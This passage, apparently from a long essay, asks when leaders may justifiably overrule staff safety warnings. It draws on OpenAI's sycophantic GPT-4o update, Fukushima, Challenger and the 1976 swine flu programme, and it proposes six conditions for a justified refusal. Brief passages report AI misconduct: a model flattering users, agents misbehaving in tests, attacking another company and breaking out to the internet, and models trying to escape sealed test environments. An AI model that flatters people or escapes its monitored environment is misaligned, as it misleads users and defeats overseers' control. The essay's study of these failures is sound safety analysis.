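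Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers, though, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable measurements more weight than the testers' subjective unease and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

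OpenAI could learn very little about the fault from the measurements, because a model will pass a test that doesn't measure flattery whether or not it flatters people. Users' approval may even have been misleading, since people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI thought that a training signal it had added, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had contributed to the problem. So the testers' unease was probably the best evidence the company had about the fault, even though it was the least precise.

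The testers' concerns could also have been strong enough to justify waiting. As the safety team example showed, a warning can be wrong three times out of four and still be worth acting on. OpenAI could have delayed a minor update by a week to find out what was bothering the testers.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would block releases because of qualitative warnings even when its other measurements looked good. But leaders can't stop a release every time somebody has a bad feeling. OpenAI's account is also a case chosen with hindsight, since companies rarely publish an explanation when testers feel uneasy and the model turns out to be fine. Staff can help by turning a vague concern into something a colleague can check within a day or two. For instance, a tester who finds a model too agreeable could ask it to assess 50 terrible business plans and count how many it praises.

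Staff still shouldn't invent a number to set against the ones on the slide. An executive who learns that "a 4% risk" came from somebody's intuition may reasonably trust the team less next time.

### Launch dates and shares

Customers and investors notice at once when leaders delay an announced launch, but nobody sees an accident that the delay prevented. Leaders therefore get blamed for the delay and get little credit for its benefit. Other teams also plan around the launch date, so each week of extra testing disrupts their work too. OpenAI's executives gave the launch date as their reason for continuing the company's poorly monitored tests, and the date also put pressure on those who tested GPT-4o.

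Owning shares in the company can add to the pressure to dismiss an estimate. Suppose an executive holds $1 billion of stock, and a delay for safety work would immediately cut the share price by 2%, costing her $20 million. The work would lower the chance of a disaster by 1.5 percentage points, and the disaster would halve the share price, so the work would save her only $7.5 million on average. She comes out ahead financially by refusing the delay, even though the disaster would cost her $500 million.

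Employees often own shares too, including some of the people who write risk estimates. Announcing a delay just before a share sale could lower the price at which the company raises money. But a serious accident at that moment would be even worse, and investors sometimes like caution. Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its pretraining delay. Public evidence doesn't show that anyone's shareholdings determined the refusals at OpenAI.

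### Why two companies may both refuse to wait

Even leaders who accept a risk estimate and want to slow down may refuse to do so alone. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to delay a model for safety work. Delaying costs a company $0.5 billion in postponed sales, plus $2 billion in business lost to the other company if the other doesn't delay. Each company that goes ahead adds 3 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost each company $40 billion through lost trust and strict new laws, which adds an average loss of $1.2 billion for each company.

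The table shows how much each company gains or loses, in billions of dollars.

| | B delays | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | A: −0.5, B: −0.5 | A: −3.7, B: +0.8 |
| A goes ahead | A: +0.8, B: −3.7 | A: −2.4, B: −2.4 |

A is $1.3 billion better off going ahead, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both go ahead and lose $2.4 billion each, although they would have lost only $0.5 billion each if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even when neither leader is ignorant or reckless. The losses in the table exclude harm to people outside the two companies.

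Different numbers would change this result. If a leader believed that going ahead would add 7 percentage points to the risk instead of 3, she would expect it to cost her own company $2.8 billion, more than the $2.5 billion she would lose by delaying alone. She would then delay whatever her rival did. A company might also delay because it cares about outsiders. If the disaster would cost them another $90 billion, going ahead at the original 3 points adds $2.7 billion to their expected losses, and a company that counted about half of that would delay by itself. So "our competitors won't stop" is a real argument, but it doesn't justify every risk. Anthropic's decision to put off pretraining without waiting for its rivals suggests that companies can bear the losses from at least some delays.

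The calls for coordinated pacing in 2026 were attempts to change this table. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for other companies. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that the companies needed to pace themselves and promised to match that commitment. The petition that some OpenAI researchers signed had a similar aim.

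A joint promise to delay isn't enough, because in the table each company would gain $1.3 billion by breaking it. Outside evaluators could help by making it harder to cheat in secret. Suppose the two companies will face the same choice again next year, and each will delay again unless it has caught the other cheating. A company caught cheating would lose next year's joint delay, which is worth $1.9 billion to it. Cheating would then lose money on average if the chance of getting caught is more than about 68%.

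A government could achieve the same thing with a fine of more than $1.3 billion for going ahead. The maximum fine under SB 53, $1 million, would make no practical difference. Companies may also need the government's help to coordinate, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

A joint slowdown gets harder to arrange with more companies. If two companies slow down and a third goes ahead, the third can take business from both. Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down, and an agreement among American companies wouldn't bind Chinese ones, which is presumably why Amodei included cooperation between countries. A more cynical explanation for these calls is that a leader can ask for a joint slowdown, get credit for being responsible, and keep going because she knows the others won't agree. The best test of her sincerity is whether she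 accepts terms that others can check and that would require her to give something up.

### What leaders know that staff may not

Refusing a request may be the right decision even when it looks wrong to the team that made it. Each safety team sees its own risk most clearly, while senior leaders have to choose between teams. Suppose they have 20 engineers to assign. Monitoring needs eight and would prevent $300 million of harm on average. Protecting the model's weights needs 12 and would prevent $500 million. A new set of biology tests needs eight and would prevent $200 million. The leaders should staff monitoring and weight protection and refuse the biology team, even though its estimate is accurate. The biology team could still conclude that the company doesn't care about biological weapons.

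Leaders may also know that a rival is about to release a similar model, that a contract pays for next year's safety research, or that another team has already fixed part of the problem. People who choose to work on safety are probably more worried about AI than most of their colleagues, just as people who choose sales are probably more optimistic about the product. Leaders have to allow for both, and for teams that inflate their requests because they expect a cut.

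This argument is strongest when the leaders' knowledge is about money, contracts or other teams' work. It is weaker when they claim to know how fast competitors are moving, because companies hide their progress and a leader who wants to launch has a motive to believe a rival is close. It has very little force on technical facts, such as whether a test environment is connected to the internet, because the staff who run the tests usually know more.

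Leaders can also explain much of what they know. If a leader told the biology team that the engineers went to a more valuable safety project, the team might still be unhappy, but it could check whether they had gone to a new product instead. Some contracts and information about rivals have to stay confidential, but a leader could share them with a few directors or a senior member of the safety staff.

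### Why willing leaders may still struggle to stop

By 2023, people concerned about AI safety were arguing that careful development would be difficult for organisational as well as technical reasons. Their argument was about a common plan in which companies use today's AI to help make the next, more powerful generation safe. The plan works only if a company checks at every step whether the next system is safe to run, and is ready to stop for as long as it takes to find out.

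One argument is that most companies couldn't follow safety procedures and pause when necessary, even if their leaders sincerely wanted to. Safety procedures are annoying, and employees who don't believe in the danger will look for ways around them, especially if earlier procedures were pointless. The signs that it is time to stop are often subtle, and people are bad at noticing facts that would force them to abandon their plans. A pause also leaves hundreds of ambitious people without their usual work. Some may worry about their jobs, and others may take their knowledge to a company that hasn't paused.

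On this view, safety has to be among a company's top three priorities, because a company with ten top priorities isn't really prioritizing any of them. Changing a company's habits also takes years. A group of Iowa hospitals that tried to learn from nuclear power stations and aircraft carriers reported that its rate of serious errors fell over about eight years. Critics replied that companies rarely become so careful unless regulators force them to.

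Events at OpenAI in 2026 support the point about noticing. Staff saw agents misbehave in May, June and early July, but the people who understood the problem weren't always the ones who could have stopped the tests. The company later adopted a rule on pausing after serious alerts, so stopping a test on a busy day now depends less on someone's courage.

Short pauses turned out to be easier than the argument suggested. OpenAI paused parts of its training twice and Anthropic delayed a major training stage, and both gave engineers useful security work in the meantime. The best-known resignations of the year also came from people who thought their companies were moving too fast, so the fear that a pause would drive away staff may have been one-sided. But OpenAI's staff had just seen their own models attack another company, which made the danger hard to dispute, and OpenAI's September pause lasted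 only 11 days. Engineers may be much less patient with a year-long pause over a risk that has not yet hurt anyone.

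## Comparable decisions in other industries

Engineers at a Japanese nuclear power company and at a contractor for the American space shuttle also asked leaders to accept a large expense or delay because of a danger that had not yet hurt anyone. Accidents followed in both cases, and courts and official inquiries obtained the kind of slides, minutes and testimony that AI companies rarely release. These records show in more detail than those from AI companies what the leaders heard, what the remedy would have cost and how they responded.

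### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima Daiichi

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. The plant's first four reactors stood on ground 10 metres above the local reference level for the sea. According to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), TEPCO originally planned for a tsunami of about 3.1 metres, based on a 1960 earthquake in Chile. In 2002 a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers gave an estimate of 5.7 metres, and TEPCO raised some of the plant's seawater pumps.

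Later that year a government earthquake research body published a more worrying forecast. It concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8, of a kind that causes large tsunamis, could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, an undersea fault zone. That included the stretch off Fukushima, where nobody had recorded one. It put the chance within 30 years at about 20% for the whole zone and about 6% for any one stretch.

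When the government ordered a new safety check of the plant, TEPCO's civil engineers had to decide whether to use the forecast. They took a model of an 1896 tsunami that began further north and moved its source to where it would affect the plant most. In the calculation, the water reached 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site and stood 5.7 metres deep on the ground where the first four reactors were.

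On 10 June 2008, TEPCO engineers presented their tsunami estimate to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the company's nuclear division. According to a 2025 Tokyo High Court judgment, they spoke for more than an hour and a half, and the height of the tsunami astonished Muto and staff from other departments. To keep the water out with a wall alone, TEPCO would have needed one about 10 metres tall, on ground already 10 metres above sea level. A breakwater out at sea could have reduced the wall to about 3 metres.

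The engineers told Muto that the forecast lacked clear evidence, but that nobody could rule it out scientifically and that experts who would review the plant wanted TEPCO to use it. In a 2004 survey, seismologists had given an average weight of 0.6 to the view that such an earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench, and 0.4 to the view that it would not happen off Fukushima. The engineers also showed Muto a provisional calculation in which a tsunami would reach the 13-metre ground around reactor 6 only once in 100,000 to a million years.

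Muto asked for more detail on that calculation, on permits for a breakwater and on ways to protect equipment, but he didn't say whether TEPCO would build anything. At a second meeting, on 31 July, the engineers estimated that a breakwater would cost tens of billions of yen (hundreds of millions of dollars) and take about four years. Muto decided to have the Society of Civil Engineers study the forecast first, and TEPCO didn't build a wall.

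The figures in front of him could support either decision. A court later put TEPCO's losses from the accident at 13.3 trillion yen. Assuming a barrier would have cost 50 billion yen and prevented any accident, it was worth its price if the chance of such an accident over 30 years was more than about 0.4%. The forecast's 6% chance of an earthquake was high enough to justify the barrier even if only one such earthquake in ten would have flooded the reactors. But if the chance of an accident was one in 100,000 a year, it was only 0.03% over 30 years, and the expected loss was 4 billion yen. Multiplying that loss by ten, the most generous British allowance for gross disproportion, gives 40 billion yen, so the barrier would still have been slightly too expensive.

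So Muto had good reason to ask which probability was right, but the answer would take years. The National Research Council reports that TEPCO and other plant operators requested the study in 2009 and expected a new method in 2013. TEPCO didn't give the nuclear regulator its 15.7-metre figure until 7 March 2011.

Four days later, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami about 13 metres high into the plant. The water reached a depth of up to 5.5 metres around reactors 1 to 4 and destroyed pumps, batteries, generators and electrical panels. Reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted down.

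### Whether the wall would have helped

A breakwater that took four years to build would have been ready in the summer of 2012 at the earliest, more than a year after the tsunami. It might also have been in the wrong place. In the 2008 calculation, the water rose highest at the northern and southern ends of the site. On the eastern side, directly in front of the first four reactors, it reached only 9.3 metres, which was lower than the ground they stood on. The actual tsunami came from a far larger earthquake and came over the eastern side as well. In June 2022 a majority of Japan's Supreme Court relied on this difference when it ruled that the government was not liable to victims. The majority reasoned that a wall based on the calculation would probably not have kept the water out.

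It is partly a coincidence that the engineers calculated 15.7 metres and the water reached roughly 15.5 metres. They were right that the site could flood, but they assumed the wrong earthquake and, for much of the site, the wrong direction for the water.

TEPCO had cheaper options. It could have moved pumps, put generators and batteries on higher ground, sealed the entrances to buildings, or kept spare equipment uphill. The National Research Council thinks these measures might not have saved the plant, but might have reduced the damage and given operators more time to restore power. It found TEPCO's lack of urgency "puzzling", because the company did spend money on protection against other dangers in those years. After an earthquake damaged another of its plants in 2007, TEPCO gave Fukushima Daiichi an earthquake-resistant emergency centre and a new fire-suppression system, and both helped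 in 2011.

TEPCO had already experienced that earthquake, whereas the tsunami was only a calculated possibility. OpenAI's leaders likewise paid for wider monitoring after a breach, not after the earlier warning.

### What the courts disagreed about

TEPCO's shareholders sued five former directors on the company's behalf. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court (2022) ordered four of them to pay TEPCO 13.321 trillion yen, about $97 billion at the time according to Fortune (2022). The sum consisted of 1.615 trillion yen for dismantling the plant and treating its contaminated water, 7.0834 trillion for compensating victims, and 4.6226 trillion for cleaning up and storing contaminated soil.

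The district court thought the government's forecast was reliable enough to oblige the directors to act. It accepted that asking the Society of Civil Engineers for a study was not unreasonable in itself, but held that the directors should have protected the plant while they waited for the results. It found that they had time to install watertight doors and walls around the main buildings and equipment rooms, and that these would very probably have prevented the accident. The fifth director was not held liable because his failure to act began only in July 2010, when it was too late for the work to prevent the accident.

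In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed the award. It agreed that nuclear operators have a duty to the public to prevent severe accidents, but it did not think the forecast made this tsunami foreseeable enough to create a legal duty to act. The research body graded its own forecasts from A to D for reliability and gave this one a C, meaning "somewhat low", for both the location and the probability of the earthquake. Before publication, government disaster planners objected that such an uncertain forecast was a poor basis for heavy spending, and the body added a warning about possible errors to the preface.

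The two courts also had different remedies in mind. The district court asked whether the directors should have ordered watertight doors, which are fairly cheap. The High Court considered a shutdown. It gave weight to TEPCO's legal duty to supply electricity and noted that the company's two Fukushima plants generated the equivalent of about 23% of the demand in its area. *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, by CNIC, a Japanese group that campaigns against nuclear power, quotes the court's view that a halt would hamper the power supply and eventually raise prices. A judge who thinks the forecast would have required a shutdown will naturally demand much stronger evidence than one who thinks it would have required watertight doors.

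The courts disagreed with some witnesses about what the company's top leaders had decided. In February 2008 the president and other senior executives attended a meeting where staff handed out slides proposing to raise the expected tsunami height from 5.5 metres to at least 7.7. A manager told prosecutors that the leaders had approved the plan, because nobody objected. The executives denied hearing any explanation of it. The High Court fully accepted neither account, finding that staff had briefly introduced the subject but that the meeting decided nothing. The minutes recorded no instructions. In the terms used earlier, this was a non-response that at least one person in the room took for acceptance.

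Prosecutors had declined to bring criminal charges, but a citizens' panel forced a trial of Muto, former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata and former vice-president Ichiro Takekuro for negligence causing death and injury. The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019, and the Tokyo High Court dismissed the appeals in 2023. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro in March 2025. Katsumata had died the previous October.

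Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, called the 2025 civil ruling "logically flawed". According to IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*, he argued that the ruling would let everyone escape liability for such negligence, since nobody can reliably predict earthquakes and tsunamis even now. The shareholders planned to appeal to the Supreme Court.

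His objection is a reasonable criticism of the law, but the High Court was deciding whether four people owed more money than any of them could ever pay. A company could reasonably spend money because of a forecast that is too weak to justify bankrupting a director who ignored it. The rulings therefore leave open whether TEPCO chose badly, even though its executives broke no law.

### Tokai and Onagawa

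The same tsunami hit other nuclear plants along the coast. This table gives the National Research Council's figures for three of them.

| Plant | Height of tsunami | Height of main site | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa | 13 m | 14.8 m | All three reactors shut down safely |
| Fukushima Daiichi, reactors 1–4 | 13 m | 10 m | Three meltdowns |
| Tokai Daini | 5.4 m | 8 m | The reactor shut down safely |

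The main site of Japan's Tokai nuclear plant was high enough to escape the 2011 tsunami, but the seawater pumps that cooled its emergency generators stood lower down, behind their own wall. After the local prefecture published a new tsunami estimate in 2007, the plant's operator, Japan Atomic Power, raised the wall from about 4.9 metres to 6.1. The tsunami would have gone over the old one. Water still got in through a section where workers hadn't finished sealing the gaps, and it disabled the pump for one generator. The other generators kept running until outside power returned two days later.

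Japan Atomic Power also took the government's forecast more seriously than TEPCO did. Muto learned from slides in June 2008 that Japan Atomic Power was already planning as if the forecast were right, so he knew that a competent operator had reached a different conclusion from the same evidence. But its Tokai plant needed only about 1.2 metres of extra wall, while TEPCO's engineers were proposing 10 metres or a breakwater, so Japan Atomic Power's leaders had a much easier decision.

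Onagawa was closer to the earthquake than any other plant and survived mainly because its owner, Tohoku Electric Power, had built it on high ground decades earlier. Before the earthquake, the site stood 1.8 metres above the height the tsunami would reach, but the earthquake lowered the coast there by more than a metre, so the margin was small.

According to the same slides, Tohoku Electric intended to consult experts about its view that it need not plan for the forecast earthquake at all, so it would be wrong to conclude that its leaders listened to the forecast and TEPCO's didn't. A generous safety margin from an earlier generation protected the company from a 2008 decision that might otherwise have looked as bad as TEPCO's.

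### The night before the Challenger launch

NASA planned to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* on the morning of 28 January 1986. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold O-rings would seal too slowly to hold back the burning gas. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

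That evening the engineers recommended by telephone that NASA not launch with the O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Following this advice would have meant a delay of unknown length. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, objected that the engineers were inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 successful flights, and that the rule might prevent a launch until April. The Public's Radio reports that NASA had already delayed this launch five times.

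NASA's managers also had a technical objection. The worst leak of hot gas past an O-ring had happened on the 53°F flight, but another flight had leaked at 75°F, so temperature didn't seem to explain the problem. NASA officials later said the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. Boisjoly couldn't quantify his concern when asked. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

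Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about 30. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch again until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, told Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and Thiokol recommended launching. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

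Lund told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. But that night, he said, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready," a change he didn't notice until days later.

No engineer could have met that standard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that if Boisjoly had proved that every seal would fail, the launch would have shown him wrong, because five of them held. The engineers had actually claimed that cold weather made a failure more likely. If they had persuaded NASA that the chance of losing the shuttle was even one in ten, waiting for warmer weather would have been worthwhile.

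Better use of existing data might have persuaded managers to delay the Challenger launch. The discussion of temperature the night before had concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings. Investigators later added the flights without damage and found a clear pattern. Only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer had heat damage to the O-rings, compared with all four flights at 63°F or colder. Thiokol and NASA had these records and could have made the comparison that night.

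The people with final authority over the launch never heard about the argument. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, chose not to tell them, and Mulloy thought the matter belonged at their own level and had been resolved there. The commission thought that senior officials would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts. Mulloy and Mason both disputed that NASA had forced the reversal. Mulloy said that Thiokol itself had asked for the private discussion, and Mason said that NASA's sharp remarks had little effect on his thinking. Boisjoly told the commission that managers were entitled to hear an engineer out and then decide for themselves.

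### The swine flu programme of 1976

A staff warning can also persuade leaders to spend heavily on a danger that never arrives. In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, died of a flu virus that scientists thought was related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Tests suggested it had infected more than 200 others on the base. David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control, the federal public health agency, recommended vaccinating the whole country. President Gerald Ford agreed in March, and Congress provided $135 million.

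Vaccination began in October, but the expected epidemic never came. About 45 million people had received the vaccine by mid-December, when officials suspended the programme because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine led to roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 450 in all.

That doesn't prove the experts misjudged the risk. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the programme for the government, found that experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic between about 2% and 20%. At 2%, spending $135 million makes sense if vaccination would prevent more than $6.75 billion of harm in a pandemic, and at 20% the figure is $675 million. The 1918 pandemic killed about 675,000 Americans, so a repeat would have done far more than $6.75 billion of harm. Even at 20%, though, the most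 likely result was that there would be no pandemic and the programme would look foolish.

A better criticism is that Sencer's proposal combined two decisions, ordering the vaccine and giving it to people. The government had to order early because manufacturers needed months to produce the vaccine, but it could have stored the doses until a second outbreak, as some experts suggested. That would have saved part of the money and avoided nearly all of the nerve disorders. However, flu can spread faster than a country can vaccinate. Ford's officials still never set a date or a condition for reconsidering, even as months passed without new outbreaks.

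### A staffing request at Meta

Massachusetts sued Meta in 2023 over Instagram's effects on young people. According to the state's complaint, Nick Clegg, who then ran the company's global affairs, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg in August 2021 asking for more staff to work on users' well-being. The state alleges that Clegg waited months without an answer, then sent a smaller request in November.

Meta says that the states suing it have quoted selectively, and that it has worked for years to protect teenagers and introduced more than 30 tools for them and their parents. This doesn't directly answer the allegation, because a company can build many such tools and still leave one request unanswered. A complaint gives only one side's account, so it is much weaker evidence than the findings about TEPCO or *Challenger*.

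If the account is right, this case is a useful example because the usual explanations don't fit it well. Clegg was one of the company's most senior executives, so the estimate had reached senior leadership. Meta made a profit of about $39 billion that year and could easily have afforded the salaries. It may still have wanted its engineers for other work, as AI companies often do.

### What carries over to AI

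Competition is the reason AI executives give most often for not waiting, but it can't explain the decisions on Fukushima or *Challenger*. TEPCO had no rival for its region's households, and no other company was about to launch a shuttle. Schedules, costs and doubts about the evidence were enough for managers to dismiss the warnings. An agreement among AI companies to slow down would therefore remove only one of several reasons for dismissing estimates.

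The most useful lesson from Fukushima for AI companies may be to decide whether a forecast is right separately from what to do in the meantime. TEPCO's leaders treated the study as a reason to postpone everything. An AI company that doubts a risk estimate could commission more tests and restrict the model's internet access while the tests run.

TEPCO and NASA had much more physical evidence about their risks than AI companies have. Japan has written and geological evidence of tsunamis going back more than 1,000 years, and engineers had an agreed method for estimating wave heights from it. NASA had 24 earlier flights with the same kind of joint. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, and safety researchers still disagree about what a dangerous model would look like in advance. If the High Court's standard applied to AI, almost no forecast of a catastrophe would be reliable enough to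 create a duty. But even with the Japanese records, the seismologists disagreed, splitting 0.6 to 0.4.

AI companies do have the large advantage of being able to experiment. TEPCO couldn't test its doors against a real tsunami, but an AI company can put a model in a sealed test environment thousands of times and count how often it tries to get out. This makes evidence about smaller failures easy to collect, though not evidence about catastrophes, and a leader who says the data are inconclusive can often get better data within days. She also has less time to use them. A three-year study took up only a small part of Fukushima Daiichi's decades of operation, whereas an AI company may replace a model within months.

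The High Court's argument about electricity also applies poorly to AI companies. TEPCO had a legal duty to keep supplying power, and a sudden shutdown could have harmed hospitals and homes. An AI company that delays a new model can usually keep selling the old one, as OpenAI did when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

These cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Courts and commissions investigated Fukushima and *Challenger* because disasters followed. When a company refuses to build a tsunami wall and no tsunami comes, nobody holds a public inquiry. Someone who read only about these two accidents would conclude that engineers who ask for a delay are nearly always right. The swine flu programme partly corrects this bias, but it became famous because the precaution itself hurt people. Historians have very little record of expensive safeguards that turned out to be unnecessary and harmed nobody.

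## When dismissing an estimate is justified

Investigators usually study a refused safety request because an accident followed, so they already know the outcome when they judge the decision. People find it hard to set that knowledge aside. Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by its result, even when the result is not evidence of how good the decision was.

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it killed 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the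 physician had the same information both times.

Across all the matched cases, a good result raised the rating by 0.70 points. The real effect may be larger, because each student saw both endings, and many remembered and repeated their first answer. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment online with 692 people, without showing each person both endings, and found the same bias.

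Outcomes are especially poor evidence of whether a decision about a rare disaster was right. Suppose two companies each face a 2% chance of a $100 billion disaster, and each refuses to spend $500 million on a safeguard. The safeguard would have cut the risk by 1.5 percentage points at the first company, a benefit worth $1.5 billion, but by only 0.1 points at the second, worth $100 million, so only the second was right to refuse. Yet both companies still have a 98% chance of escaping the disaster.

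A bad outcome is some evidence about the quality of a decision when we don't know what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey add that this is especially true if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead us. Outsiders often don't know what leaders at AI companies knew, so they can reasonably become more suspicious after a break-in. Once they have the e-mails and test results, they should judge leaders by what those leaders knew or could easily have found out. For example, an executive who never asked whether the test machines could reach the internet can't defend herself by saying she didn't know.

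NASA has applied this standard to a 2024 flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, which had thruster trouble while carrying two astronauts to the International Space Station. Both got home unharmed, but Michigan Public (2026) reports that investigators found the leadership "overly risk-tolerant". NASA also declared the flight a "Type A mishap", its most serious category. According to ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026), NASA administrator Jared Isaacman said the agency should have done so from the start, and blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing on board and flights on track.

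### Six conditions for a justified refusal

If the outcome can't show whether leaders were right to dismiss an estimate, we have to look at how they decided. These are six candidate conditions:

1. The leader can name the premise of the estimate that is wrong.
2. The evidence against the estimate doesn't come only from people who want to ship the product.
3. A cheaper measure would reduce the risk as much, or the cost is out of proportion to the harm, including harm to outsiders.
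4. The leader can reverse the decision in time, and has said what would make her reconsider it.
5. The company has recorded the decision and the reasons for it.
6. The author of the estimate can appeal to someone independent.

A leader who dismisses an estimate because she disputes the danger needs to name a wrong premise in it and have evidence from someone without a stake in the release. If she refuses the spending only because of the cost, she doesn't have to name a wrong premise. In either case, she should keep the decision reversible, record it and allow an appeal.

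These six conditions combine ideas from three American government procedures and *Warnings* (2017), a book by Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy, two former White House national security officials. Clarke and Eddy tried to work out how to recognise a correct prediction of disaster before it comes true. They suggest asking questions about the warning, the person who gives it, the people who must decide, and the critics. No regulator or researcher has proposed the six conditions as a set, and nobody has tested whether leaders who meet them all make better decisions.

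### Naming the wrong premise

A leader who thinks an estimate is wrong should be able to point to a specific mistake, because staff can check that but not a claim that the safety team is always too gloomy.

This condition comes mainly from NASA's procedure for formal dissent. An employee can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and file a dissent. NASA (2023) requires the two sides of a dissent to write down together the facts they agree on, then their positions, reasons and recommendations. They present these jointly to the next level of management. A manager who overrules the dissent must explain why to the dissenter and to the managers above.

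But a leader can have good reason to doubt an estimate without knowing which premise is wrong. If a forecast depends on ten independent steps and each is 90% likely, the forecast is only about 35% likely, even though each step looks convincing. Making this argument meets the condition, because staff can then dispute whether the steps are independent or whether the harm requires all ten. The objection also only lowers the estimate, and about a third of a very large risk may still justify the expense.

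NASA holds dissenters to a similar standard. A dissent needs a clear rationale and can't be "vague or unyielding opposition". This could exclude some important warnings. For example, the testers who felt that GPT-4o's sycophantic update was slightly off before its release might have struggled to give a clear rationale.

### Evidence from people without a product to ship

Clarke and Eddy ask whether the critics of a warning have a personal or professional interest in its being wrong. A critic with such an interest may be right, but he would probably reject the warning even if it were correct, so his opinion is weaker evidence.

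Suppose a warning has raised the chance that a system is dangerous to 25%. A product manager calls 95% of safe systems safe, but also 80% of dangerous ones. If he calls this system safe, the chance of danger falls only to about 22%. If an independent tester who also calls 95% of safe systems safe, but only 20% of dangerous ones, calls it safe instead, the chance falls to about 7%.

NASA pays for this kind of independence. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, investigators recommended that the engineers who set technical requirements have no responsibility for schedules or costs. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) describes how NASA now has engineering and safety staff whose funding and reporting lines are separate from those of the projects they check.

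Almost everyone at an AI company may own shares, and safety staff also have an interest in showing that their work matters. Outsiders may be more neutral but know less about the system. The company can partly avoid this problem if both sides agree on a test before anyone runs it, including which results would count against the warning. An executive who owns many shares can then rely on the result without asking anyone to trust her motives.

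### Cheaper measures and excessive costs

*Backfitting*, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule in the eCFR, sets two main requirements for making the owner of an approved reactor improve it. The improvement must substantially increase the overall protection of the public or national security, and that increase must justify the direct and indirect costs. These costs include lost operating time, most of which Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) excludes.

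So the NRC has to justify the safeguard, and the owner doesn't have to prove that the reactor is safe without it. Thiokol's engineers faced a similar burden before the *Challenger* launch. But if the public would otherwise lack "adequate protection", the NRC must order the improvement even if the benefits don't justify the cost. Cost can then affect only how the owner reaches that level of protection, and the owner can usually choose the cheapest way.

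The current rule dates from 1988. According to guidelines from the NRC, a federal court had thrown out the previous version because it left unclear whether the agency would consider costs when deciding what protection was adequate.

An AI executive who follows the same logic can always refuse a measure if a cheaper one works equally well, but can refuse on grounds of cost alone only if people already have adequate protection without it. The NRC also considers whether a change would make a reactor more complicated and so less safe. AI safeguards can have similar side effects. For example, a monitor with access to every system gives an attacker one more thing to break into.

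An executive can make any safeguard look too expensive by choosing a low enough probability of harm. But if reasonable estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, she hasn't shown that the cost is excessive.

### Reversing the decision in time

A wrong refusal does little damage if the company corrects it before anyone gets hurt, but a safeguard may take too long to build once the leader changes her mind. If live monitoring takes six weeks to build and the first sign of trouble comes two days before a break-in, the monitoring won't be ready in time. The leader could avoid this delay by having engineers build the system now and switch it on only if a particular sign appears.

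A leader who dismisses an estimate should say in advance what would change her mind, for example by promising to start monitoring if any agent reaches the internet. Otherwise each new incident may look only slightly worse than the last, and she may never feel that it is time to act.

None of the three government procedures contains this whole condition. The NRC will reopen a settled technical disagreement only if there is significant new information, which lets staff raise the issue again but also protects managers from repeated complaints. The need to state what sign would prompt reconsideration comes from the swine flu programme of 1976, whose officials never named one.

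Some disasters may give no warning. Forbidding leaders from ever refusing to spend on preventing them would be too strict, because employees could then win any argument by imagining a sufficiently sudden catastrophe. It makes more sense to require much stronger evidence for a refusal when the leader won't get a second chance.

### Keeping a record

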